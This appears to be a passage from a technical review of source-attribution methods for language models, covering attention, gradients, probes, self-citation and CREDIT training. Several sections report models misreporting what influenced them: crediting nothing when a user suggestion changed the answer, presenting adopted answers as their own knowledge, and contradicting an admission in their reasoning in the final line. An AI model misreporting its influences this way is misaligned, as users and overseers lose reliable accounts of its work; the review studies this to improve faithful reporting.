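Using attention weights instead seems to require less computation, since the model computes them anyway. But each layer of a language model has several attention heads, and each head assigns its own weights to the earlier tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so every answer token comes with 1,024 sets of weights. The usual shortcut is to average them.

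Attention heads have different functions, and averaging over them can hide the useful ones. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which the model Phi-3.5-mini reads a report of an American football game and lists a kicker's field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 puts high weight on exactly those numbers in the report, while two other heads put theirs on passages that seem unrelated to the answer.

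Some attention goes to tokens with no content. *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the "attention sink", where many answer tokens put much of their attention weight on punctuation or on the marker that opens the text.

Attention also contributes to the whole predicted distribution, including tokens the model didn't choose. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to the evidence for both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also cite Jain and Wallace (2019), who found that one can often change a model's attention weights without much effect on its output.

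### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, who also led the work on ContextCite, and his colleagues give each head a coefficient that reflects how well its attention predicts the effect of removing a source. Their method is AT2 (Attribution with Attention). The score of a source s is

score(s) = Σ θₕ × aₕ(s)

where the sum runs over all heads, aₕ(s) is the total attention that head h gives the tokens of s, averaged over the answer tokens, and θₕ is the head's coefficient. Here are invented numbers for a model with two heads, where the coefficients are 1.0 for the first and 0.1 for the second:

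| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Plain average | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A (the bridge) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.305 |
| Source C (the opera house) | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.225 | 0.090 |

The plain average puts Source C first, and the AT2 score puts Source A first.

To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues take 2,000 prompts with the model's answers and randomly remove sources from each prompt 32 times. They then choose the coefficients that make the summed scores of the remaining sources correlate most closely with the log-odds of the answer. AT2 reuses these coefficients for every answer, whereas ContextCite fits a new linear model each time. Fitting the coefficients takes about 64,000 forward passes, as many as ContextCite would use on 2,000 answers. After that, each attribution takes less than half the time of a forward pass and about an eighth of the time of a backward pass.

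Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three sets of questions. They measured how far the answer's log-probability fell when they removed the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 did consistently better than average attention, and about as well as a separate linear model fitted to each answer with many removals. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, for which average attention was quite inaccurate. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

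AT2 also beat a gradient baseline, but that baseline was simpler than MIRAGE. It used the log-probability of the whole sentence, with no contrasting token, so it is still unclear whether AT2 is better than MIRAGE.

In a test on HotpotQA, the model answered again using only the passages that AT2 scored highest. Its answers improved more than when ContextCite's method chose the passages using 32 removals. This suggests that AT2 finds passages that matter to the answer, though a good search tool without access to the model's internals might also help by discarding irrelevant passages.

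Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested AT2 on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They attributed the final response to parts of that reasoning and to the supplied passage, if there was one. AT2 again outperformed average attention and the gradient baseline.

This only partly identifies which document an answer came from, because AT2 learns from removals in which the reasoning stays fixed and can still mask a source's effect. One would then have to attribute the relevant step of the reasoning to the documents.

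AT2 also adds up a separate contribution from each source, so it can't represent a case in which either Source A or its copy would be enough without the other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights don't capture such interactions.

### Matching hidden states and adding grammar

Phukan and colleagues (2024) compare hidden states instead. As Ding and colleagues describe it, the method averages the hidden states of a phrase in the answer, slides a fixed-size window over the documents, and picks the window whose average is most similar. The measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two average vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Ding and colleagues used a window of eight tokens.

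Ding and colleagues prefer attention from a single layer, just above the middle of the model, averaged over its heads. For each answer token, they keep the two document tokens with the most attention and discard any that stand alone, which removes many attention sinks. The evidence for a phrase consists of all the document tokens that remain for any of the phrase's tokens.

The method then corrects for the fact that ordinary language models can't look ahead. In the example "The company earned one million dollars and two million dollars in 2012 and 2013, respectively," the model processes "one" before it reaches "million dollars" or "2012", so its attention at that point may not identify the right document. A parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, finds the nearest verb above "one" in that structure, here "earned", and the words that depend on that verb.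 Rules discard the parallel items that belong to the other fact, "two million dollars" and "2013". Finally, the method adds the evidence for the remaining words to the evidence for "one".

Ding and colleagues compared the methods on two data sets, QuoteSum and VERI-GRAN. In one test, they counted how frequently each method found the passage or sentence that human annotators had marked as the evidence. In the other, the model wrote its own answers, and they measured how far the log-probability of a phrase fell when they removed the passage that the method had chosen. These are the results for Qwen2 7B:

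| Method | QuoteSum: marked evidence found (%) | QuoteSum: fall in log-probability | VERI-GRAN: marked evidence found (%) | VERI-GRAN: fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage | – | 0.81 | – | 0.13 |
| Gradient (as in MIRAGE) | 71.3 | 5.70 | 64.5 | 3.47 |
| Averaged hidden states | 80.4 | 5.85 | 67.1 | 3.47 |
| Attention alone | 79.4 | 4.08 | 70.9 | 2.39 |
| Attention with grammar | 93.3 | 6.17 | 84.6 | 3.48 |
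| Best possible passage | – | 6.41 | – | 4.03 |

Attention alone found the evidence marked by people more often than the gradient method did, but the gradient method was much better at finding the passage the model relied on. A developer who tested only against human labels would therefore have chosen the less faithful method. However, the answers in the first test came with the data sets rather than from Qwen2, which may have lowered the gradient method's score. The difference between the methods may therefore not be only a matter of plausibility versus faithfulness.

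The grammatical step accounts for most of the improvement. When Ding and colleagues added it to token-by-token matching of hidden states, accuracy with Qwen2 rose to 89.4% on QuoteSum and 81.9% on VERI-GRAN, not far below the results for attention with the same step. Their version of the older hidden-state method may also be a weak baseline, since with Llama 2 it found 77.1% of the marked evidence on QuoteSum, whereas Phukan and colleagues reported 87.5%.

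### Why similarity does not show use

Matching hidden states appears to measure use fairly well on these figures, but the second test covers only phrases whose probabilities changed when all the documents were removed. Ding and colleagues selected these phrases with step 1 of MIRAGE, so the documents had already been shown to matter, and the method only had to identify which one did. This selection leaves out the case where similarity is most likely to fail, in which the model wrote the answer from memory and a document happens to agree with it. In the bridge example, "1883" in the answer and "1883" in Source A refer to the same event, so their hidden states would probably be similar whether or not the model had copied the year.

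Ding and colleagues matched hidden states in Llama 2 to attribute answers that Qwen2 had written. Removing the chosen passages from QuoteSum prompts lowered Qwen2's log-probability by 5.97, compared with 5.85 when they used Qwen2's own hidden states. They take such results as a sign that their methods work for any generating model, including closed ones. But a method that does as well with another model's internals is probably detecting that two texts have the same content, rather than how the generating model used them. It works here because both data sets concentrate on phrases copied word for word from the documents, and the passage with the same words is usually the one that affected the answer. The BoolQ comparison, where one model's average attention predicted almost nothing about another's removal scores, is a reason not to expect this elsewhere.

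Qi and colleagues make the same objection to hidden-state matching, that it doesn't capture the documents' influence on what the model wrote. Gradients and AT2's learned attention weights are more plausible measures of use, because gradients track how the output responds to the source and AT2's weights are fitted to the effects of removing sources.

### Reading whether the answer came from memory

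*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) addresses the simpler question of whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's parameters. It uses a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's hidden states as input.

It is difficult to get examples where the right label is certain. Brink and colleagues took names of people, places and other things from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. They used three kinds of prompt to test whether the model could supply each name without the passage, and counted a name as known if any of them worked. For a known name, they deleted every mention of it from the passage, so that the model had to answer from memory. For an unknown name, they left it in and deleted a different name, so that the model had to take the answer from the prompt. This gave them between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of Llama-3.1-8B,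 Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The simplest version that uses all layers takes a weighted average h of the layers' hidden states at the first token of the answer, and computes

p(from memory) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets w, b and the layer weights. On passages from unseen articles, its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) was 0.91 to 0.92. Reading the last token of the name and using a small neural network instead of a linear formula raised this to as much as 0.96. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passage reached 0.65 to 0.68, so there are some giveaways in the wording but not enough to explain the result.

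The linear probe also worked on other data without further training. It was right on 92% to 99.6% of SQuAD questions that the model could answer only with the accompanying paragraph, and on 95.5% to 99.6% of questions from WebQuestions, which has no paragraphs. A probe that only detected whether a paragraph was present would have done just as well, so Brink and colleagues ran three controls.

- They paired questions that the model could answer from memory with irrelevant paragraphs. The probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory.
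- They chose irrelevant paragraphs that happened to contain the answer's exact words. The linear probe's accuracy fell to 72%, and the neural network's to 54%, close to guessing.
- They gave the model relevant paragraphs for facts it already knew. The probe attributed 87% of these answers to the prompt.

The first control rules out the simplest shortcut, but the second shows that another remains. In the training data, the passage always contains the answer when the label is "prompt" and never does when the label is "memory". A probe could therefore learn to detect whether the answer is in the prompt, and the drop to 72% suggests that this one partly did. Some of the predictions counted as errors may be correct, since the model might have copied the answer from the irrelevant paragraph.

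The third control matters most for citations because both sources were available, but nobody knows the right labels for it. Abbas and colleagues' test with altered values is somewhat reassuring, since Qwen2.5-7B also followed the passage 87% of the time when it already had the value in memory. The two experiments used different questions, so the near-identical figures are partly coincidence, but both suggest that models usually take a known fact from the prompt when they can. A stronger check would run a test like Abbas and colleagues', apply the probe to the original prompts, and see whether its labels predict which answers change.

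Brink and colleagues also tested the linear probe on prompts that contradict what the model knows. Its macro-F1 was 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for an earlier probe trained on such conflicts. It did badly on some subjects, such as corporate facts (for example, which company owns a product), where it scored only 0.37 with Mistral-7B because the training data contained almost no such facts.

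A reliable probe would help an engineer find answers that are likely to be wrong. When a SQuAD question required memory and the paragraph was irrelevant, an answer the probe traced to the prompt was up to 70% more likely to be wrong. When the question required the paragraph, an answer the probe traced to memory was about 30% more likely to be wrong. But many answers from the right source were also wrong, and the probe can't identify which document an answer came from.

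### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs from the model | What it identifies | Cost per answer | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | Gradients and probabilities | Single tokens, merged into documents | Two forward passes, plus one backward pass per selected token | None, or labelled examples for the cutoff |
| AT2 | Attention from every head | Tokens, sentences or passages | Less than half a forward pass | About 64,000 forward passes per model |
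| Attention with grammar | Attention at one layer | Tokens, merged into passages | Part of a forward pass, plus parsing | A parser and rules for each language |
| Hidden-state matching | Hidden states at one layer | Short windows of text | Part of a forward pass, plus comparisons | None |
| Probe | Hidden states at one token | Prompt or memory | Almost nothing | Up to 10 hours on one GPU per model |

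All of these methods need more access than providers of closed models give. Even with an open model, fast inference software often doesn't store attention weights, so a developer has to recompute them from saved hidden states, as AT2 can. Ding and colleagues found the gradient method much slower than attention with grammar, at 2.9 seconds per phrase on QuoteSum compared with 0.05. On ASQA, a data set with longer prompts, the gradient method needed three GPUs and almost 22 seconds per phrase.

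AT2 and the probe must be refitted for each new model, and probably after each update. AT2 therefore best suits a system that answers thousands of questions with the same weights. MIRAGE suits someone who has a few answers to examine and no training data.

The result also depends on the method in ways the citations don't show. Qi and colleagues warn that scoring document tokens differently in step 3 could significantly change how faithful MIRAGE is, but they left that comparison to later work. Treating the scores as a shortlist to test is a precaution that takes little compute. If AT2 or MIRAGE points to three sources out of fifty, removing those three one at a time takes four forward passes, including one for the full prompt, and shows whether the generating model's answer depended on any one of them. Also removing all three together would catch duplicates within the shortlist, but not a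 copy that the method had ranked too low to include.

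## Asking the model what it used

Someone using a closed model through a chat window can't use forced decoding, gradients or probes, but can still ask the model which sources it used. In self-citation, a common kind of self-report, the prompt numbers the sources and tells the model to put a source number after each sentence. In the bridge example, the model might write "The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883 [1]", where 1 stands for Source A. This takes a few extra tokens, and the reader gets the citations with the answer.

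The model produces the "[1]" by predicting the next token, as it does with all its text. At that point its attention can reach the hidden states it computed while writing "1883", so some trace of where the year came from may be available. But ordinary training does little to teach the model to use that trace. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) notes that developers have mostly used annotations from people or expensive proprietary models to train models to cite. An annotator who sees only the sources and the sentence can mark which sources support it, and would write "[1]" whether the model had copied the year from Source A or remembered it. A model that learned perfectly from such examples would be good at identifying sources that support a sentence, but its citations wouldn't show whether it had used those sources to write it.

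Early models often failed to follow the citation format, including the two that Qi and colleagues tested. On LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a citation F1 of 19.7 when simply prompted to cite, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o. The format is no longer the obstacle. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven frontier models to end each answer with a line naming what they had relied on, and got a readable line in 98.9% to 100% of responses.

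### Planting words to move a citation

Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the cited document had a causal effect on the statement. They derived a test from this requirement. If adding irrelevant text to the prompt doesn't change the answer, it shouldn't change the citations either.

Wallat and colleagues ran the test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained specifically to give answers grounded in documents. For each question, the model received five Wikipedia passages. The researchers picked a phrase for which the model had cited a document, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". They appended the phrase to a different document, ran the model again, and checked whether it now cited that document for the phrase. It did so 12% of the time when they used a random document, 57% when they used one that the model had marked as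 relevant but not cited, and 55% when they used one that it had already cited for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan, whose Joker example came from a repeat of this test, found much lower rates of 2.9% to 14.8% for relevant but uncited passages. Their model was different and far smaller, but the two studies also counted differently. Wallat and colleagues' 12% is a share of the cases in which the old phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. If they calculated the 57% in the same way, it is 36% to 40% of all cases. Command R+ could also cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the altered document and keep the original. Khan and Bhuyan's model had to give exactly one citation per sentence, so it could cite the altered passage only by dropping the old citation.

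Khan and Bhuyan also added a control, in which they made every change to the prompt except planting the words. It mattered most for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. Khan and Bhuyan had selected these passages because the model cited them, so the citation rate in the control was 100%. With the words planted, the model cited them somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time, which would look like widespread unfaithfulness without the control. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the chosen phrase only, which should avoid the worst of this problem, but they had no such control.

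Neither experiment shows that the new citation is false. The planted words come from the model's own answer, and a model that reads them may rely on them. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes adding text doesn't change what the model relies on, and that checking this would require looking inside the model. If the assumption holds, at least one of the two citations, before or after the addition, must be unfaithful; otherwise both could be faithful.

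Training a model to search and answer well may not make it cite much more honestly. Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other groups had trained from it, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. On one set of Wikipedia-based questions, the planted words redirected 14.0% of the original model's citations and 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of the agents'. The experiment could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

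### SelfCite: a reward for citing what the model used

Chuang and colleagues reward the citation itself. For a statement r, a set of cited sentences E and the full context C, the reward is

reward(E) = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The first term is high if the cited sentences alone are enough for the model to write the statement, and the second is low if the model can't write it without them. Chuang and colleagues derive this as the sum of two scores. One is the fall in log-probability from removing the cited sentences, a leave-one-out score for the whole set. The other is the change in log-probability from removing everything else.

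Here is the reward for four possible citations of "The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883". The calculation uses the earlier log-probabilities and new invented values for the prompts that contain one source, which are −2.1 for Source A, −6.0 for B and −6.1 for C. With no sources, the value is also −6.1.

| Cited | Log-probability with only the cited sources | Log-probability without them | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
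| A | −2.1 | −6.0 | 3.9 |
| B | −6.0 | −2.1 | −3.9 |
| A and B | −2.0 | −6.1 | 4.1 |
| A, B and C | −2.0 | −6.1 | 4.1 |

The reward clearly separates Source A from Source B. But it is slightly higher for citing everything than for citing Source A alone, because Source B helps a little and there is no penalty for unnecessary citations. Chuang and colleagues therefore reject citations longer than 384 tokens unless they consist of a single sentence.

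Chuang and colleagues use the reward in two ways. In the first, which needs no training, the model proposes ten citations for each statement, usually fewer than five of them distinct, and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. The second trains the model on pairs of answers with the same statements but different citations, so that it learns to prefer citations with higher rewards. Because those citations tend to be longer, the researchers pad the shorter citation in a pair with random nearby sentences. Without the padding, the model learned to make its citations longer instead of better, and its F1 on HotpotQA was 60.5 instead of 71.5.

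They started from LongCite-8B, a model already trained to cite sentences. Its average F1 on LongBench-Cite rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with selection, to 77.9 with training, and to 79.1 with both. On HotpotQA, keeping the citation to which the model assigned the highest probability lowered F1 from 64.1 to 63.4, while keeping the one with the highest reward raised it to 68.8. The effects of removing sentences evidently contained information about good citations that the model did not use when it wrote them.

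The reward measures use, so it would favour citing Source B for the misread date of 1870. In the benchmark, GPT-4o grades whether the cited sentences support the statement. SelfCite therefore shows that rewarding use can improve support, which makes sense when the model usually reads its sources correctly. The benchmark can't show whether the citations also became more faithful.

This procedure also doesn't specifically teach the model to say that it used no source. If the model remembers the date, the sentence is about equally probable with or without Source A, and every possible citation has a reward near zero. The program still picks the citation with the highest reward.

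### CREDIT's removal test

Zhou and colleagues' method, CREDIT, trains a model to end its answer with a line naming what it relied on, such as "RELIED ON: your suggested answer (X)" or "RELIED ON: none". The label comes from a removal test that uses resampling instead of forced decoding. Every piece of information in the test points to a known answer.

1. Ask the question with the information present, and record the model's answer.
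2. Remove the information and ask four more times.
3. Count how many of the four answers match the one that the information pointed to.
4. Call the information influential if the model gave that answer with the information present and at most one of the four matches. Call it non-influential if at least three match, or if the model did not give that answer in the first place. If exactly two match, leave the case out.

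Two examples from Zhou and colleagues illustrate the labels. Asked which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*, Qwen3-8B answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times without help, but "J.R. Ewing" when a user suggested that name. None of the four unaided answers matches the suggestion, so the suggestion was influential and the correct last line would name it. Asked how many houses there are in a game of Monopoly, the model answered 32 when a user suggested 32, and also all four times without the suggestion. The suggestion was therefore non-influential, and the correct last line is "RELIED ON: none".

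Four samples give a rough label when the model is unsure. In the earlier resampling example, the model answered 1883 in 30 of 100 runs without Source A. With only four such runs, Source A would be labeled influential about 65% of the time and non-influential about 8% of the time, and the case would be left out otherwise. Few of Zhou and colleagues' cases were this uncertain. When they simulated fresh samples from the observed counts, 97% to 98% of the labels stayed the same.

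For citations, the definition is a bigger limitation than the sampling, because it counts information that the model used but did not need as non-influential. In Abbas and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-7B usually followed the passage even when it had the value in memory. If it could recall those values reliably, the removal test would label most of the passages non-influential, and CREDIT would train the model to write "none" for values it had taken from the passage. Zhou and colleagues say that they measure whether the answer depends on the information, not whether the model relied on it internally.

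### Eleven frontier models

Zhou and colleagues score the lines with balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the influential information that the model credits and the non-influential information that it leaves uncredited. A model that always credits the information, never credits it or guesses at random scores 0.50. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions but also 65% of non-influential ones, leaving 35% uncredited, so it scored (0.71 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.53.

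The test used 1,708 trivia and common-misconception questions. Each came once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one, in the form "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. These are six of them:

| Model | Influential suggestions credited (%) | Non-influential suggestions credited (%) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
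| GPT-5 mini | 71 | 65 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 2 | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31 | 7 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 23 | 0.66 |

Nine of the eleven models credited only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 credited more, but also credited many suggestions that had made no difference. When a model named nothing in the last line, it disclosed the influence elsewhere in its answer in at most 3% of the cases where a suggestion had changed the answer.

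Some of this may come from the instruction, which was to name any information "that your answer depends on". A model that compares a suggestion with what it remembers and then agrees might reasonably attribute its answer to its own knowledge. Zhou and colleagues tried a stricter instruction on three open models, which was to name only information without which the answer would be different. Balanced accuracy rose by 0.04 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B and did not improve for the other two, so the wording explains little for these models. They don't report results with the stricter instruction for the frontier models.

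The cases are also unusual. Wrong suggestions seldom swayed the frontier models on trivia, so most of the cases where a suggestion influenced them come from the misconception questions. The expected answer to some of those questions is an odd phrase such as "No comment", which a model may give only because the user proposed it. The influence also came from a user's hunch rather than a retrieved document. The results are strong evidence that current models don't reliably report influence, but they don't give an error rate for document citations.

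### Training the last line

CREDIT builds its training data without human annotation. It has the model answer questions with extra information in the prompt, finds the label for each answer, and replaces only the last line of the model's output with the correct one. The model then trains on the result, with its original reasoning and answer unchanged.

Balanced accuracy on 105 trivia questions with user suggestions rose for all four models that Zhou and colleagues trained:

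| Model | Untrained | After CREDIT | Influential suggestions omitted (%) | Non-influential suggestions credited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 100 → 14 | 1 → 14 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 19 → 6 | 21 → 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 66 → 7 | 14 → 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 56 → 19 | 19 → 12 |

On the questions they gave the frontier models, the trained models scored 0.79 to 0.81, still well above the best frontier model's 0.66.

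A control with shuffled labels shows that the gain comes from the labels. Each training example received the last line of another example chosen at random, which kept the format but made the content meaningless. After this training, the model credited influential and non-influential suggestions at the same rate, 22%, for a score of 0.50.

Zhou and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, by adding a sentence to the reasoning in the training examples which said that the suggestion was shaping the answer. The reasoning then scored 0.74, but the last line, which is what the user sees, scored 0.50. The scores were similar (0.73 and 0.50) when the training objective excluded the last line of the examples. The gap therefore doesn't seem to come from that line, which was the model's original and often read "none" even when the suggestion was influential. A developer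 who monitors the reasoning may see an admission that the user doesn't.

The 0.86 figure includes many easy cases. When an answer repeats a user's wrong suggestion, the suggestion is almost always the cause, so a rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores 0.94 to 0.99 on wrong suggestions without consulting the model. The hard cases are those where the answer matches the suggestion but might have been the same without it. Accuracy on matching answers is therefore a better measure of what the model learned. The rule can only score 0.50 on them, while CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.77.

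### New kinds of source, and the errors that remain

The full CREDIT training covers four kinds of information: user suggestions, retrieved passages, the output of tools such as a web search, and answers from another AI. Zhou and colleagues compared it with training on user suggestions alone. These are the balanced accuracies for Qwen3-8B:

| Information | In the full training? | Untrained | Suggestions only | Full CREDIT |
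|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggestion | Yes | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Tool output | Yes | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | Yes | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Metadata attached to the question | No | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| User who claims expertise | No | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Note in the system prompt | No | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Long passages from another benchmark | No | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.77–0.84 |

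Training the model for honesty about suggestions alone made it worse at reporting the influence of tools and passages. It had learned to write either "your suggested answer" or "none", and it wrote "none" in 63 of 75 cases where a tool's output had determined the answer.

The full training transferred to two new kinds of information but not to notes in the system prompt. Paraphrasing the metadata cut the improvement from 0.24 to 0.04, partly because the untrained model already did better on the paraphrased version.

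The last row is the most relevant to document citations. Its passages come from FaithEval, a benchmark in which each passage supports a false answer to a science question. The untrained model credited the passage in 98% of influential cases but also in 65% of non-influential ones, which is close to citing any passage it is given. After training with CREDIT, the model credited the passage in 86% to 92% of influential cases and 21% to 38% of non-influential ones across three training runs.

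Real prompts usually contain several sources. With two sources that disagreed, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.64 to 0.75, although the model had trained only on single pieces. But when the influential source was another AI's answer, both trained Qwen models named it only 8% to 9% of the time. On these prompts, crediting whichever source the answer matched scored 0.84 for Qwen3-8B, higher than the trained model's own report did.

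Across six kinds of information, the trained Qwen3-8B made 339 errors (197 omissions and 142 false credits) in 2,121 responses. Annotators examined 50 of each type. In 48 of the 50 false credits, the model would have given the answer anyway. One of these was the Monopoly answer, where the trained model credited the user's suggestion of 32 and added "I would not have given this answer without it", although it had given that answer four times out of four without the suggestion.

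In 32 of the 50 omissions, the model presented an adopted answer as its own knowledge, as it did with J.R. Ewing. In another 12, it left out metadata or a system-prompt note. In one of these, the question was which leader Ramón Mercader assassinated. The model answered "Leon Trotsky" four times without help, but "Fidel Castro" when a tag in the prompt gave that name. At the end of its reasoning, it drafted a line crediting the tag, but then wrote "none" in its final line. When the trained model drafted a line in its reasoning, the final line contradicted the draft 26% of the time, up from 2% before training.

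Most of the other errors were doubtful labels. Annotators questioned 8 of the 100, including one where the judge had not accepted "rain" as a match for "raindrops".

For someone who can rerun the model, doing so without the suggestion is better than asking the model what it used. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a single extra answer generated this way would reproduce their labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though this is optimistic because that answer was one of the four used to set the label. CREDIT is for readers who have only one response and can't rerun the model, and for information that nobody can remove without changing the task.

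### Does a model explain itself better than another model could?

CREDIT's labels describe a model's behaviour, so another model could in principle learn to predict them. If it did so equally well, asking the generating model would have no special value. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that their models introspect. They found that a simple classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer could predict fairly well which adopted suggestions were influential, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Adding the model's own last line raised the score to 0.87, so the line contained some information that the question and suggestion did not. Because a simple classifier is a weak comparison, a stronger test would give the same training to a second language model.

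In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on models' predictions of their own behaviour. They asked a model, for example, whether its reply to a given prompt would be an odd or even number, or what the reply's second character would be. The model had to answer without first writing out the reply or any reasoning. They then ran the prompt separately to see the actual reply. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new data sets from 32.6% to 49.4%.

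Binder and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama predicted itself better than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. When they changed a model's behaviour by further training, without giving it any facts about the change, its predictions followed the new behaviour. They suggest that the model may simulate itself, working out internally what it would reply and then reporting a property of that reply. However, the models failed on questions about long outputs such as stories, and the training did not carry over to related tasks.

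Li, Guo and colleagues came closer to attribution in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: B", and trained it to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B to make the same predictions about Qwen3-8B.

| Model predicting Qwen3-8B's answers | Whole prediction right (%) | Whether the answer changes (F1) |
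|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4 | 87.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 | 44.4 |

Without training, being the generating model gave almost no advantage. The untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the hint mattered in about half of the cases. With training, it beat the other model by 25 points.

That advantage may not come from Qwen's knowledge of its own workings. To say what it would answer without the hint, Qwen can work out its answer to the question, whereas Llama has to guess what a different model would say. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues more generally that when two models have learned from different data or have different tendencies, one may predict itself better because of those differences, without any introspection. A fair comparison therefore needs a second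 model that is as similar as possible to the first.

Another of Li and colleagues' experiments includes such rivals. They trained several models to describe in words what features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to. These features are directions in Llama's hidden states that respond to particular kinds of text. The first column of figures gives another language model's rating of how closely the descriptions match reference descriptions. The second tests the models on whole hidden states, a kind of input they were not trained on, and measures how well their descriptions predict where those states are active. Both scores are out of 100.

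| Model describing Llama-3.1-8B | Features | Whole hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The closely related models did about as well as the model itself, and the more distant models did worse. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings, but they also report that performance rises with the similarity between the two models' internals. Similarity seems to explain these figures better. The 70B model's result is hard to interpret because its hidden states have a different size, so they had to add a learned conversion. When that conversion started from random values, the 70B model scored only 63.9 and 12.6.

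A model with the right training therefore predicts its own behaviour better than an unrelated model does, but a closely related model may do equally well. One could run the same comparison for CREDIT by giving Llama-3-8B the prompts, answers and removal labels of Llama-3.1-8B, training both models to write the last line, and comparing their accuracy on answers that agree with the source. If Llama-3.1-8B were clearly more accurate, that would suggest that something in the generating model had informed its report. If the two did equally well, the reports would still be useful to a reader, but a developer could get them from either model.

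## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

A method can do well on one test of attribution and badly on another, as attention did in Ding and colleagues' comparison. A reported score therefore means little unless the reader knows what the test compared the attribution with.

### What each test measures

| Test | A method does well if | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels | it picks the sources that annotators marked | Support |
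| Grading by a validator | the cited sources entail the claim | Support |
| Top-ranked removal | the answer becomes much less probable without its highest-scoring sources | Necessity |
| Top-ranked sources alone | the model still answers correctly with only those sources | Sufficiency |
| Linear datamodeling score | its scores predict the effects of new removals | Accuracy about removals |

The labelling rules of *CiteEval* (2025), a benchmark for citations, show why human labels measure only whether a source supports a sentence. Annotators may attribute a sentence to the model's own knowledge only if it can't be found in the sources or reasonably inferred from them. If a source gives a date, the annotator has to credit that source even if the date in the answer came from the model's own knowledge.

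The top-ranked removal test takes the *k* sources with the highest scores, removes them together, and measures the fall in the log-probability of the answer:

drop(k) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the k highest-scoring sources, Q)

In the bridge example, removing Source A lowers the log-probability from −2.0 to −6.0. A method that ranks Source A first has a drop of 4.0 at k = 1, and a method that ranks the opera house first has a drop of 0.0.

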